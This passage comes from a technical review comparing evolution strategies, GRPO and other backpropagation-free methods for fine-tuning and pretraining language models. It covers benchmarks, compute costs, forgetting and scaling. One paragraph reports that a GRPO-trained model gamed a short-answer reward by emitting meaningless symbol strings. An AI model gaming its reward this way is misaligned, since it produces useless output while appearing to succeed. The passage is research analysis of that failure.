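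The size of ES's lead depends on the baseline. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, the best GRPO score for Qwen-2.5-3B was 32.5%, which put ES 28 points ahead. The February 2026 revision added stronger baselines, and the lead shrank to 17 points. Those baselines may still have been too weak. Qiu and colleagues say they searched for the best settings for each reinforcement learning run, but in their appendix they describe a search only for the older baselines and say the newer ones used their software's default settings.

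In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for short answers. With GRPO, the model sometimes exploited the reward by producing brief strings of meaningless symbols, unless they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This did not happen with ES, even without a penalty, and the ES results varied much less between runs. At similar rewards (0.919 for ES and 0.911 for GRPO), the ES model's outputs had moved about half as far from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, so it is weak evidence on whether ES resists reward hacking in general.

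Qiu and colleagues found ES competitive on standard maths benchmarks with three published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. They had no validation set and chose which ES checkpoints to report partly by how they scored on the test benchmarks, which probably made ES look somewhat better than it was. The reinforcement learning models also started from a different version of Qwen, and one was trained on different data.

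The largest gains came on puzzles that the original models almost never solved. On ARC-AGI, where the model has to infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another, Qwen-2.5-14B went from 0.2% to 29.5%. On Sudoku, Qwen-2.5-3B went from 2.5% to 69.5% according to the main table, or from 2% to 66.5% according to the appendix. The Sudoku puzzles were 4 × 4 rather than the usual 9 × 9. Training on them took 64 million attempts, since there were 2,500 updates and in each, 32 copies of the model attempted 800 puzzles apiece. Neither puzzle experiment included a reinforcement learning run for comparison.

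### EGGROLL and larger populations

Thirty copies is a small population partly because separate copies are slow to run. A chip works most efficiently when it loads a weight matrix once and applies it to many inputs, which is how companies serve many users at once. In ordinary ES, each copy has its own version of every matrix, so the chip has to load each copy's matrices separately. Earlier programs compensated by having each copy answer hundreds of questions.

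*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which reduces the computing resources the copies need by giving them simpler perturbations. In the simplest case, each perturbation is a *rank-one* matrix, made by multiplying a column of random numbers, a, by a row of random numbers, b. LOZO uses similar low-rank perturbations.

The main benefit is in the forward pass. If x is the input to a layer and W is the original weight matrix, the output of a perturbed copy is:

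x(W + σab) = xW + σ(x·a)b

The first term uses only the original weights, so the chip can calculate it for every copy in one large matrix multiplication. The second term differs for each copy but takes very little compute, because x·a is a single number that then multiplies the row b. For an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, the first term takes about 134 million operations per token and the second takes about 33,000.

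The combined update can have a rank higher than one because it averages many different rank-one perturbations. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, as models grow, EGGROLL's updates approach those of ordinary ES, even when each perturbation has rank one. At large population sizes, EGGROLL ran more than a hundred times faster than ordinary ES and reached up to 91% of the speed of plain batch inference. Each generated answer can come from a different perturbed copy of the model, which allows populations in the thousands or, in a pretraining experiment, over a million.

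Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its score rose from 13% to 30% on AIME24 and from 7% to 33% on AIME25, two editions of an American mathematics competition for school students. Each edition has 30 problems, so the model solved about five more problems on the first and eight more on the second. On HMMT25, another school competition, its score rose only from 11% to 13%. The results suggest that the method works at this scale, but three small tests leave the size of the improvement very uncertain.

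Sarkar and colleagues also benefited from fine-tuning RWKV-7, a family of recurrent models that need the same amount of memory however long the text is. Most large language models are transformers, whose memory use grows with each token they generate, so running as many copies in parallel would take more memory.

### Closer comparisons with GRPO

In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison using Qiu and colleagues' ES code and a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of maths problems, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight cases:

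| Task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO. This is true of most results in their table, but the gap was 22 points for Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown.

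That exception may help explain why the two groups disagree. Llama-3.2-1B's ES scores on Countdown are close, at 16.8% for Qiu and colleagues and 15.2% for Abdi and colleagues, but its best GRPO score was 14.9% in the first study and 37.6% in the second. The two groups may have tested the models on different puzzles, and Abdi and colleagues report the best score at any point in training, but those differences would have affected the ES scores too. Qiu and colleagues' GRPO runs therefore probably fell short of what GRPO could achieve, at least on this model.

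ES and GRPO also score similarly in more recent results. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ES*, report average GSM8K scores across five models of 72.1% for plain ES, 73.3% for GRPO and 73.5% for their version of ES, which weights questions by difficulty and replays selected ones.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that ES beat GRPO on three of four tasks with Qwen3-4B after 100 updates, and on all four after 300. But ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO in the 100-update runs and 11 times as much in the 300-update runs. The 100-update ES runs generated 600,000 answers per task, about 15 times as many as GRPO, which generated about 40,000.

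Ba and colleagues gave the two methods equal computation, counting 8 FLOP per weight per token for GRPO and 2 for ES. ES could therefore generate 32 answers to each question, one from each copy, for every 8 from GRPO. If GRPO instead uses 10 FLOP, the higher estimate, it had a quarter more computation than ES.

The table gives two measures of accuracy, both as average percentages. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single answer is correct, and *Pass@32* is the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. The first three models were trained on GSM8K and tested on six tasks, including general knowledge and programming. The last model was trained on harder maths problems and tested on four sets of maths problems.

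| Model | Pass@1: before | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO did better on pass@1 for all four models, and ES did better on pass@32. On Qwen2.5-7B, ES lowered pass@1 slightly. Ba and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much variety each method preserves in a model's answers. GRPO tends to make a model's most likely solutions even more likely. This helps when the model has one attempt, but it leaves fewer alternatives than ES does if those solutions are wrong. Ba and colleagues also report that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which shares authors with Qiu and colleagues' paper, found the same pattern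 when it compared ES-trained models with published reinforcement learning models on maths.

A high pass@1 helps someone who asks a question once. Pass@32 matters more when a program can check multiple answers, for example by running tests on code, and keep one that works. The ES advantage over GRPO on pass@32 is modest, between 0.9 and 3.4 points.

Developers could also combine the two methods, a next step that Qiu and colleagues list in a 2026 conference poster. Ba and colleagues used ES for half of the updates and GRPO for the other half. On the hard maths tests, starting with ES gave a pass@1 of 52.3%, nearly matching GRPO, and a pass@32 of 79.2%, slightly better than ES alone. The combination worked less well on the models trained on GSM8K, and for Llama-3.2-3B it left pass@32 below its original level. A combined run would still contain backward passes, but fewer than a GRPO run of the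 same length.

### Forgetting and the size of the update

Abdi and colleagues also found that ES can damage skills the model already had. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO, but with ES it kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving after about 200 updates, so the later ES updates lowered the HellaSwag score with little gain on Countdown.

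They attributed the forgetting to the size of the weight changes. After 500 updates, the ES model's weights had moved about a thousand times as far from their starting values as the GRPO model's. GRPO also left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while ES changed most of them.

In April 2026, Hoy and colleagues explained why ES moves the weights so far. If a weight has no effect on the reward, backpropagation gives it a slope of zero and leaves it unchanged. ES changes that weight randomly in each copy of the model, then updates it by averaging those changes using rewards that don't depend on them. The average is rarely exactly zero, so the weight moves slightly in a random direction. Normalising the rewards keeps these random steps about the same size throughout training, even when the copies barely differ in quality.

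Over many updates the steps form a *random walk*. If none of the weights affected the reward, the expected distance would follow a simple formula:

expected squared distance = α² × T × d / N

where T is the number of updates and d is the number of weights. For Qwen3-4B, with a step size of 0.00075, 4.02 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 updates and 174 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 and 1.8. Nearly all of the movement under ES was therefore random drift, with a small useful component.

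Much of this drift is harmless. When Hoy and colleagues gradually blended the ES model's weights into the GRPO model's, accuracy on the trained tasks stayed high throughout. Ba and colleagues found that they could undo most of the changes ES had made, starting with the smallest, with little effect on accuracy in the trained task, because a small share of larger changes accounted for most of the improvement.

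But enough drift does cause damage. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row, with 100 ES updates for each. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The clearest loss was on Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy on Countdown, the first task, fell from 37.4% to 20.3% by the end of the sequence. With GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. They ran the Llama experiment only once.

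In August 2026, Ba and colleagues found that ES mostly preserved other skills, even though it moved the weights over 40 times as far as GRPO did. For all three models trained on GSM8K, average pass@32 on the other tasks rose with ES and fell with GRPO. They suggest a different explanation for Abdi and colleagues' finding, which is that the model had overfitted to its small training set. They also point out that the finding came from one model, one training task and one test of old skills.

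The results may conflict less than they seem, because Ba and colleagues used a smaller step size. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so two passes in batches of 64 took them about 230 updates. With their step size of 0.00025 and 32 copies, the random-walk formula implies that each weight typically drifted about a quarter as far as in Hoy and colleagues' four-task runs. Hoy and colleagues also saw much worse forgetting with 300 updates per task than with 100. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how many updates ES makes and how large they are, so smaller steps, more copies or earlier stopping should reduce it. Overfitting may still contribute, since Hoy and colleagues trained on only 200 examples per task.

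### Population size in larger models

Ba and colleagues found that, over a small range of sizes, larger models lost less reward when ES used fewer copies. This matters because ES would soon need too much compute for large models if the number of copies had to grow with the number of weights. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies. After 300 updates, cutting the number of copies from 64 to 16 lowered the average reward by 0.035 for the model with 0.5 billion weights, by 0.005 for the one with 1.5 billion and by 0.003 for the one with 3 billion. With only 8 copies, the smallest model got worse as training went on.

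One possible reason is that larger pretrained models have more ways to improve at a task, so a random perturbation is more likely to find one. But the larger models also scored closer to the maximum, which left less room for population size to make a difference. With 64 copies, the rewards were 0.53, 0.84 and 0.90. A harder task would be a better test of the largest model. The successful runs on 14-billion-weight models, including Qiu and colleagues' ARC-AGI run with 50 copies, suggest that populations don't need to grow in proportion to model size, though none of these studies used a larger model.

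### Why ES does best with one reward per answer

When a model learns from a text of 1,000 tokens, it has 1,000 correct next tokens to learn from, and backpropagation combines the errors on all of them into an exact slope for every weight. A zeroth-order method reduces the same text to one loss value per copy of the model, which loses most of that information.

In reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, much of that information is missing. The model may write 1,000 tokens, but the score often depends only on whether the final answer is right. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same credit, including useless steps in a correct response and good steps in a wrong one. Backpropagation still calculates the slopes exactly, but from a much cruder signal, so its advantage over ES shrinks.

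Longer answers also make GRPO's estimate of which choices helped noisier, because GRPO explores by choosing each token partly at random. Qiu and colleagues' version of ES adds randomness only once, when it perturbs the weights, and each copy then always picks the most likely next token. Vemula and colleagues' 2019 analysis also suggests that a long wait for the reward is a disadvantage for methods that search over actions. The work of searching over actions grows with the fourth power of the number of steps before the reward arrives, while the work of searching over weights grows with the square of the number of weights.

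Qiu and colleagues add that averaging over many perturbed copies smooths a reward that jumps abruptly as the weights change, though they say this still needs direct evidence.

These arguments explain why the gap narrows, but they don't imply that ES should perform better. ES discards information that GRPO uses. In Hoy and colleagues' runs, each ES update generated 6,000 answers but reduced them to 30 average scores, one for each copy, while GRPO used each answer's score separately. That may be one reason why ES needed so many more answers. Ba and colleagues found that, with equal computation, GRPO raised GSM8K accuracy by 7.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.0 on Llama-3.2-3B, while ES raised it by 2.9 and 3.9.

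ES has a clearer advantage when the reward depends on several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used ES to make a model's statements about its own knowledge agree with how it answers. The model is asked a question and, separately, whether it knows the answer, and the reward depends on both responses. According to the paper, standard backpropagation can't do this because it treats the two as independent inputs. A reinforcement learning method could probably work around that by giving both responses a shared reward, but ES needs no workaround because it only requires a score for each copy.

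Both methods need a model that already succeeds occasionally. If every copy scores zero, the rewards are identical and give ES no direction in which to change the weights. Qwen-2.5-14B solved only 0.2% of the ARC-AGI tasks before training, and even that ability came from pretraining on a large body of text.

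## Training language models from scratch without backpropagation

The zeroth-order and ES results so far all began with models pretrained with backpropagation. Avoiding backward passes altogether would mean pretraining without them too, starting from random weights. Several groups have tried this since 2025. Their models learn to predict text, but they usually do so far worse than backpropagation-trained models of the same size, even after much more computation.

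### Compute per update grows with the square of the model size

The error formula for zeroth-order estimates gives a relative squared error of (M − 1) / n when a model has M weights and the estimate uses n random directions. With 8.44 million weights and 64 directions, that is about 130,000, so the noise in the estimate is about 360 times as large as the gradient.

Suppose a developer doubles the number of weights and wants to keep the relative error the same. The formula requires twice as many directions, and so twice as many forward passes. Each forward pass also takes twice as much compute, because it uses every weight. The compute for one update therefore quadruples, whereas with backpropagation it would only double. In general, the compute per update without backpropagation grows as M², as Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model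 Sharding*.

An update with n directions takes 4n FLOP per weight per token, compared with 6 for backpropagation, so an update with 64 directions takes 43 times as much compute. Reducing the relative error to 1 in the model with 8.44 million weights would require 8.44 million directions, and each update would use about 5.6 million times as much compute as a backpropagation update. For a model with 70 billion weights, the factor would be about 47 billion.

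Using fewer directions reduces the compute needed for each update, but the total still grows as M². If n stays fixed and the number of weights doubles, the largest safe step is about half as long, so the run needs about twice as many updates, and each update takes twice as much compute.

Larger batches of text don't help much either. When Chaubard and colleagues raised the number of directions from 64 to 1,024, the measured error of the estimate fell by 94%, as the formula predicts. The same sixteenfold increase in batch size reduced the error by 47% in a partly trained model and by only 0.3% in an untrained one.

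### Why the fine-tuning shortcut is missing

This argument doesn't apply to MeZO because the loss of a pretrained model seems to curve strongly in only a few directions. During pretraining, the model has to learn spelling, grammar and facts all at once, which involves many more directions, so the argument probably still applies there.

In *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models*, Allaire, Le Digabel and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in the gradients of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They split the gradient of each weight matrix into independent directions and measured the strength of each. When they fine-tuned the model on Shakespeare, a few directions came to dominate within 1,000 steps. In pretraining, the strength spread over more directions as the run went on.

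They summarised the spread with the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions matter. If the squared strengths of the directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio is:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is 20 when twenty directions are equally strong and close to 1 when one direction dominates. If one direction has strength 100 and nineteen others have strength 60, the ratio is about 17.8. During pretraining, the ratio rose to roughly 30% of the layer's width.

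This evidence is indirect, because the effective rank argument concerns the curvature of the loss, not the gradient. But it fits how zeroth-order pretraining behaves. The gradient is most concentrated at the start of the run, when noisy estimates should work best. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026), purely zeroth-order pretraining stalled early, while AdamW, the standard optimizer for pretraining with backpropagation, kept improving on the same budget.

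### Transformers with 20 million to 1.5 billion weights

The loss in these experiments, measured in *nats*, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻³, or about 1 in 20.

Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues (2025) made one of the first attempts in *Zeroth Order Optimization for Pretraining Language Models*. They trained a 20-million-weight transformer, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, on eight GPUs. With one random direction per step, as in MeZO, the loss diverged. Training made progress only with three or more directions. With 20 directions, the loss reached 8.17 after 30 hours, while backpropagation reached 8.02 in 2.5 hours.

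Those two losses are close mainly because the backpropagation run did so badly. A loss of 8.02 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The run used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fixed learning rate, without the momentum and adaptive step sizes that AdamW adds.

The zeroth-order method did better when it had fewer weights to train. Allaire and colleagues took the model they had trained with backpropagation, reset one layer of about 400,000 weights, and froze the rest. Retraining that layer gave a loss of 8.02 with the zeroth-order method, using one random direction, and 7.98 with backpropagation. They propose pretraining a whole model this way, one block at a time. In their test, however, they used backpropagation to train the first block, which held about half of the model's weights.

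They also argue that noisy estimates help pretraining, because the loss rose from 7.98 to 8.02 when they reduced the noise. But the difference and the experiment were both small, and later studies found that averaging over more directions usually lowers the loss.

The later paper on GPT-2 introduced a method called KronZO and tested it on GPT-2 Small, which has 125 million weights. KronZO builds each large perturbation from two small random matrices. For a weight matrix of 768 by 2,304, it draws one matrix of 24 by 48 and another of 32 by 48, then replaces each number in the first with a copy of the second multiplied by that number. This takes 2,688 random numbers instead of 1.8 million. Unlike LOZO's perturbations, the result does not have a low rank.

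KronZO also selects a direction instead of averaging. At each step it tries 33 directions, takes a trial step along each, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. If the resulting loss is worse than all of the last ten, it skips the update. Allaire and colleagues ran each method for 10,000 steps on web text:

| Method | Final loss | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.0 | – |
| LOZO | 8.82 | 7.2 |
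| MeZO, averaging 50 directions | 8.62 | 6.7 |
| MeZO, selecting from 33 directions | 7.01 | 6.7 |
| KronZO | 6.95 | 7.5 |
| Backpropagation with SGD | 3.50 | 0.3 |

KronZO closed about a third of the gap between MeZO and backpropagation. Nearly all of that gain came from selecting a direction, since MeZO did almost as well when it also selected one. LOZO came last, although it beats MeZO at fine-tuning. This would make sense if low-rank perturbations miss much of what a model has to learn in pretraining.

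KronZO and backpropagation processed the same amount of text, but KronZO needed 99 forward passes per step, which is about 33 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation. KronZO's full run would take about 21 hours at the reported speed, compared with 50 minutes for backpropagation. KronZO used less memory, 0.5 gigabytes compared with 1.5.

The gap grew with model size. On GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, backpropagation reached 2.85 and KronZO reached 8.21. Backpropagation did better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while KronZO did worse, as the M² argument would suggest.

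### A million copies of an integer-only model

By contrast, Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL with 1,048,576 perturbed copies of a small model for each update.

They also designed the model around the method. It is a recurrent network, like RWKV-7, and reads text one character at a time. All its weights are 8-bit integers, and it has no activation functions. Its layers still do more than multiply and add, because results too large for 8 bits are cut off at the maximum. Rounding and cutting off values make the network hard to train with backpropagation, which needs smooth slopes, but EGGROLL can train it because it only needs a score for each copy.

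The model has six layers with a width of 256. On MiniPile, a collection of varied text, its best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation, reached 3.58. A byte is about one character of English, and a nat, another unit of loss, is about 1.44 bits.

This is one of the few published cases in which a forward-only method beat backpropagation at pretraining a language model, but the comparison favoured EGGROLL in two ways. First, the transformer was trained with plain SGD, which is a weak baseline for transformers. Second, Sarkar and colleagues matched the two runs by data rather than compute. Each update used 16 sequences of text in both runs, but the EGGROLL run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

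The run used so much compute because it repeated the same work many times. Each copy read 100 characters per update, so roughly a million copies processed about 105 million characters. But there were only 16 different sequences, totaling 1,600 characters, and about 65,000 copies read each one. Sarkar and colleagues present this as a way to turn extra compute into better results when data is scarce. The result doesn't show that EGGROLL would do better if both methods had the same compute, and the differences in architecture and number format make it harder to say what caused the lower loss.

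The experiment shows that population size matters in pretraining. With only two copies, roughly equivalent to MeZO, the model did much worse on the same data. But the returns may diminish at the top of the range. Sarkar and colleagues earlier reported 3.41 bits per byte with 262,144 copies, so using four times as many improved the result by only 0.01, unless other settings also changed.

### Larger recurrent networks

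Recurrent networks also suit forward-only training because it can use less memory. Backpropagation normally stores the network's intermediate values for every character it reads, so memory use grows with the length of the text. A zeroth-order method can discard these values as it goes.

Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, used this to train recurrent networks with up to 1.1 billion weights as language models, and with up to 4.3 billion in a simpler test of memorising a single batch of data. They averaged over 96 or 512 directions per step. For language modelling they used the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, in sequences of only 10 characters. The table shows the validation loss in nats per character:

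| Weights | Backpropagation | 96 directions | 512 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.42 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| 1 million | 2.40 | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| 10 million | 2.84 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| 100 million | – | 2.58 | 2.47 |

Chaubard and Kochenderfer's table only partly supports their conclusion that their zeroth-order method matches or outperforms backpropagation. The method did slightly better at 100,000 weights, but backpropagation did better at 1 million. The method's large lead at 10 million weights came from a backpropagation run that overfitted and did worse than much smaller models also trained with backpropagation. Stopping earlier or using more text might have prevented the overfitting. At 100 million weights, backpropagation ran out of memory on their GPU.

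Making the zeroth-order models larger also didn't improve them. With 512 directions, the smallest network, which had 100,000 weights, reached the lowest loss. The work shows that a billion-weight network can fit on one GPU during zeroth-order training, but not that the extra weights are useful.

The paper's most striking claim is that the method can learn up to 19 times faster than backpropagation, measured in steps. The figure comes from the memorisation test, which used a network of only 300,000 weights. Each step with 512 directions takes 1,024 forward passes, or about 340 times the arithmetic of a backpropagation step, so the zeroth-order run needed about 18 times as much arithmetic overall, even with 19 times fewer steps.

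Spreading the passes over more GPUs can shorten a run without reducing this total. Chaubard and Kochenderfer report that a step for the 1-million-weight network took 31.1 seconds on one GPU and 0.29 seconds on eight. Eight GPUs alone can't explain a hundredfold speedup, so the two measurements probably differed in something besides the number of GPUs.

### Splitting a model into independent experts

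In September 2026, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré tried to get around the M² cost by changing the model. Their system, SOMA, consists of several small recurrent networks, called experts, which train separately:

1. Briefly train one starting network on general text.
2. Sort the training text into as many groups as there will be experts, putting documents with similar words together.
3. Copy the starting network once for each group, and train each copy only on its own group, with its own loss.
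4. To predict new text, compare its opening with the groups, choose up to four experts, and average their predictions.

The third step reduces the noise by giving each expert its own loss. When one loss covers the whole model, perturbing any weight adds noise to the estimate for every other weight. With separate losses, an expert's estimate contains noise only from its own weights. If N experts each have M/N weights, the relative squared error falls from about M/n to about M/(Nn).

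The compute needed to keep the error fixed falls by the same factor. The number of directions each expert needs is proportional to M/N, and so is the compute for each pass through it. The total compute is therefore proportional to M²/N² per expert and M²/N for all N experts. If a developer adds more experts of the same size, the compute per update grows only in proportion to the total number of weights, as it does with backpropagation.

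Chaubard and colleagues checked the effect on noise in a model with four experts. Using separate losses instead of their sum reduced the error by a factor of 4.02, close to the predicted 4. With the same starting weights, data and perturbations, it also lowered the test loss by 0.035 nats per byte after 1,000 updates. Late in training, after 10,000 updates, the reduction was only about 0.0003.

The main comparison gave several models of about 8.44 million weights roughly 150 GPU-hours each. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages:

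| Model | Directions per update | Updates | Test loss (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 64 | 65,000 | 1.76 |
| Single model | 64 | 30,000 | 2.00 |
| Single model | 256 | 1,320 | 2.11 |
| Single model | 1,024 | 839 | 2.00 |
| Single model, EGGROLL | 1,048,576 copies | 7,400 | 2.21 |

The order was much the same on Wikipedia text, where the two experts scored 2.07, the single models 2.25 to 2.36, and EGGROLL 2.49.

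About half of the experts' lead came from learning more per update. After 30,000 updates each, the two experts had reached 1.87, compared with 2.00 for the single model. The rest came from speed, because the smaller networks ran more efficiently on the GPUs and the experts didn't have to exchange data. The single models with 256 and 1,024 directions ran on 16 and 32 GPUs, which had to combine their results at every update. The run with 1,024 directions reached 2.00 after sampling fewer than half as many directions in total as the run with 64, so it might have come out ahead with faster communication.

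The other comparisons are also inexact. The EGGROLL model had a different recurrent design and used ordinary decimal numbers instead of the original's integers, so its result is weak evidence about the integer model. Chaubard and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for the larger numbers of directions. In a fairer but much shorter test, they gave the single model and the two experts equal tuning and three repeat runs. The experts did better each time, by an average of 0.04.

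The comparison with backpropagation is much less favourable. Chaubard and colleagues trained models of the same sizes both ways and compared their validation losses at about 100 GPU-hours:

| Number of experts | Zeroth-order | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 2.02 | 1.18 |

The hardware and settings differed somewhat between the columns, but not enough to explain a gap this large. A loss of 1.01 means the model typically gave the correct next byte a probability of 36%. The best zeroth-order result, a loss of 1.83, corresponds to a probability of 16%.

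In the backpropagation column, where there is no perturbation noise to reduce, splitting raises the loss from 1.01 with one network to 1.18 with eight. Each expert is smaller and sees only part of the text, and the experts can't share what they learn, so each has to learn general things like grammar separately, beyond what the starting network already knew. With zeroth-order training, the benefit of lower noise outweighed these losses with two experts, but the two effects nearly cancelled out with eight at this budget.

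Chaubard and colleagues trained up to 256 experts, each with about 33,000 weights. Each expert went through its share of the text about 700 times. After 41,900 GPU-hours the validation loss was 1.71, far above the 1.02 that a single network reached with backpropagation in 50 GPU-hours. Here too, the extra weights were of little use to a zeroth-order method. A much smaller model, with eight experts and 272,000 weights in total, reached a slightly better loss of 1.69 in about 1,070 GPU-hours by using 1,024 directions per update.

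Apart from EGGROLL, the zeroth-order models in this study also used one exact derivative to train the output layer, with perturbations training the rest. The slopes for the output layer depend only on the numbers entering it and the errors in its predictions, so the program can calculate them without sending anything back through the network. SOMA is therefore forward-only but not strictly gradient-free, and a legal definition that added only "gradient-free methods" to a backward-pass test might not cover it.

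### The largest runs so far

The largest of these language-modelling runs by number of weights are KronZO's on GPT-2 XL and the one with the 1.1-billion-weight recurrent network, and neither produced a good language model. The run with 256 experts probably used the most arithmetic. Chaubard and colleagues' operation counts imply about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 9,000 times less than the estimate for Llama 3 70B. The same amount of arithmetic could train a 1.5-billion-weight model on about 80 billion tokens with backpropagation, whereas this run produced a model with 8.44 million weights.

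No larger forward-only pretraining run appears to have been published between September and early December 2026. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, the November paper that found that zeroth-order pretraining stalled, instead uses forward passes to assist an ordinary training run. Chips that serve users run these passes on their spare capacity to measure the curvature of the loss, and the training run uses the measurements to choose better steps. The run would still include backward passes, but some of the computation that speeds it up would happen on hardware that performs none.

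## Forward gradients, which compute a slope during the forward pass

Zeroth-order methods estimate the slope of the loss along a random direction by comparing the loss at nearby points. *Forward-mode automatic differentiation*, a technique from 1964, calculates that slope exactly in a single pass. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) used it to train neural networks and named the resulting estimate the *forward gradient*. Researchers have since fine-tuned language models with up to 13 billion weights this way, but the accuracy is still well below backpropagation's.

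### Carrying a rate of change with every number

Forward mode replaces each number in the calculation with a pair, known as a *dual number*. The first half is the ordinary value. The second is the rate at which that value changes as the weights move along a chosen direction v. Every operation has a rule for both halves. To add two pairs, the program adds the values and adds the rates. To multiply them, it uses the product rule:

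(a, a′) × (b, b′) = (a × b, a′ × b + a × b′)

The two-weight model used earlier to explain MeZO has the loss x² + 3y². At the point (1, 1), with the direction (1, −1), the calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Value | Rate of change along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | −1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| y² | 1 | −1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −2 |
| 3y² | 3 | −6 |
| Loss | 4 | 2 − 6 = −4 |

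MeZO's two passes also gave exactly −4, but only because this loss is quadratic, which makes the errors on the two sides cancel. For the loss x⁴ at x = 1, the true slope is 4, and two passes with ε = 0.1 give 4.04. A smaller ε reduces that error, but if ε is too small, the two losses are so close that rounding distorts their difference. Forward mode avoids this tradeoff because it doesn't use ε.

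But the direction is still random. Multiplying the slope of −4 by the direction (1, −1) gives the estimate (−4, 4), the same as before, while the true gradient is (2, 6).

Baydin and colleagues prove that such estimates are right on average if the numbers in v are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. In the example, the estimate for x is:

2v₁² + 6v₁v₂

The first term averages 2, the true slope, because v₁² averages 1, and the second averages zero. But in any single estimate the second term mixes in the other weight's slope, so the estimate is 2 − 6 = −4 for the direction (1, −1) and 2 + 6 = 8 for (1, 1). A model with a billion weights has almost a billion such terms in the estimate for each weight, so the error grows with model size, as it does for MeZO. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (Wang, Markou and Campbell, 2025) reports that the cosine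 of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. For 16 million weights that is about 1/4,000, so the two are almost perpendicular.

### Memory, arithmetic and differentiable code

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that forward mode doesn't have to store activations for a backward pass. On RoBERTa-large, Malladi and colleagues found that backpropagation used 24.2 gigabytes of memory beyond the model itself, compared with 0.83 for forward mode and 0.33 for plain inference. Forward mode needs more memory than inference because it tracks a rate of change alongside each value.

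Gradient checkpointing removes most of this memory advantage. In *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (2026), Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B using 12.2 gigabytes of memory in forward mode, 11.7 with checkpointed backpropagation and 6.0 with two forward passes. Forward mode also used slightly more memory than checkpointed backpropagation on OPT-13B. Forward mode does better on very long computations. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports that forward mode's peak memory stayed the same at every length tested, while checkpointed backpropagation's grew with the square root of the length.

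The product rule also adds arithmetic. Besides multiplying its input by its weights, each layer has to multiply the input's rate of change by the weights, and the input by the weights' rates of change. These three matrix multiplications take about 6 FLOP per weight per token, the same as backpropagation, compared with 4 for MeZO's two passes. Panchal and colleagues found the same ratio on Llama, with 432 trillion operations per step in forward mode and 289 trillion for two passes.

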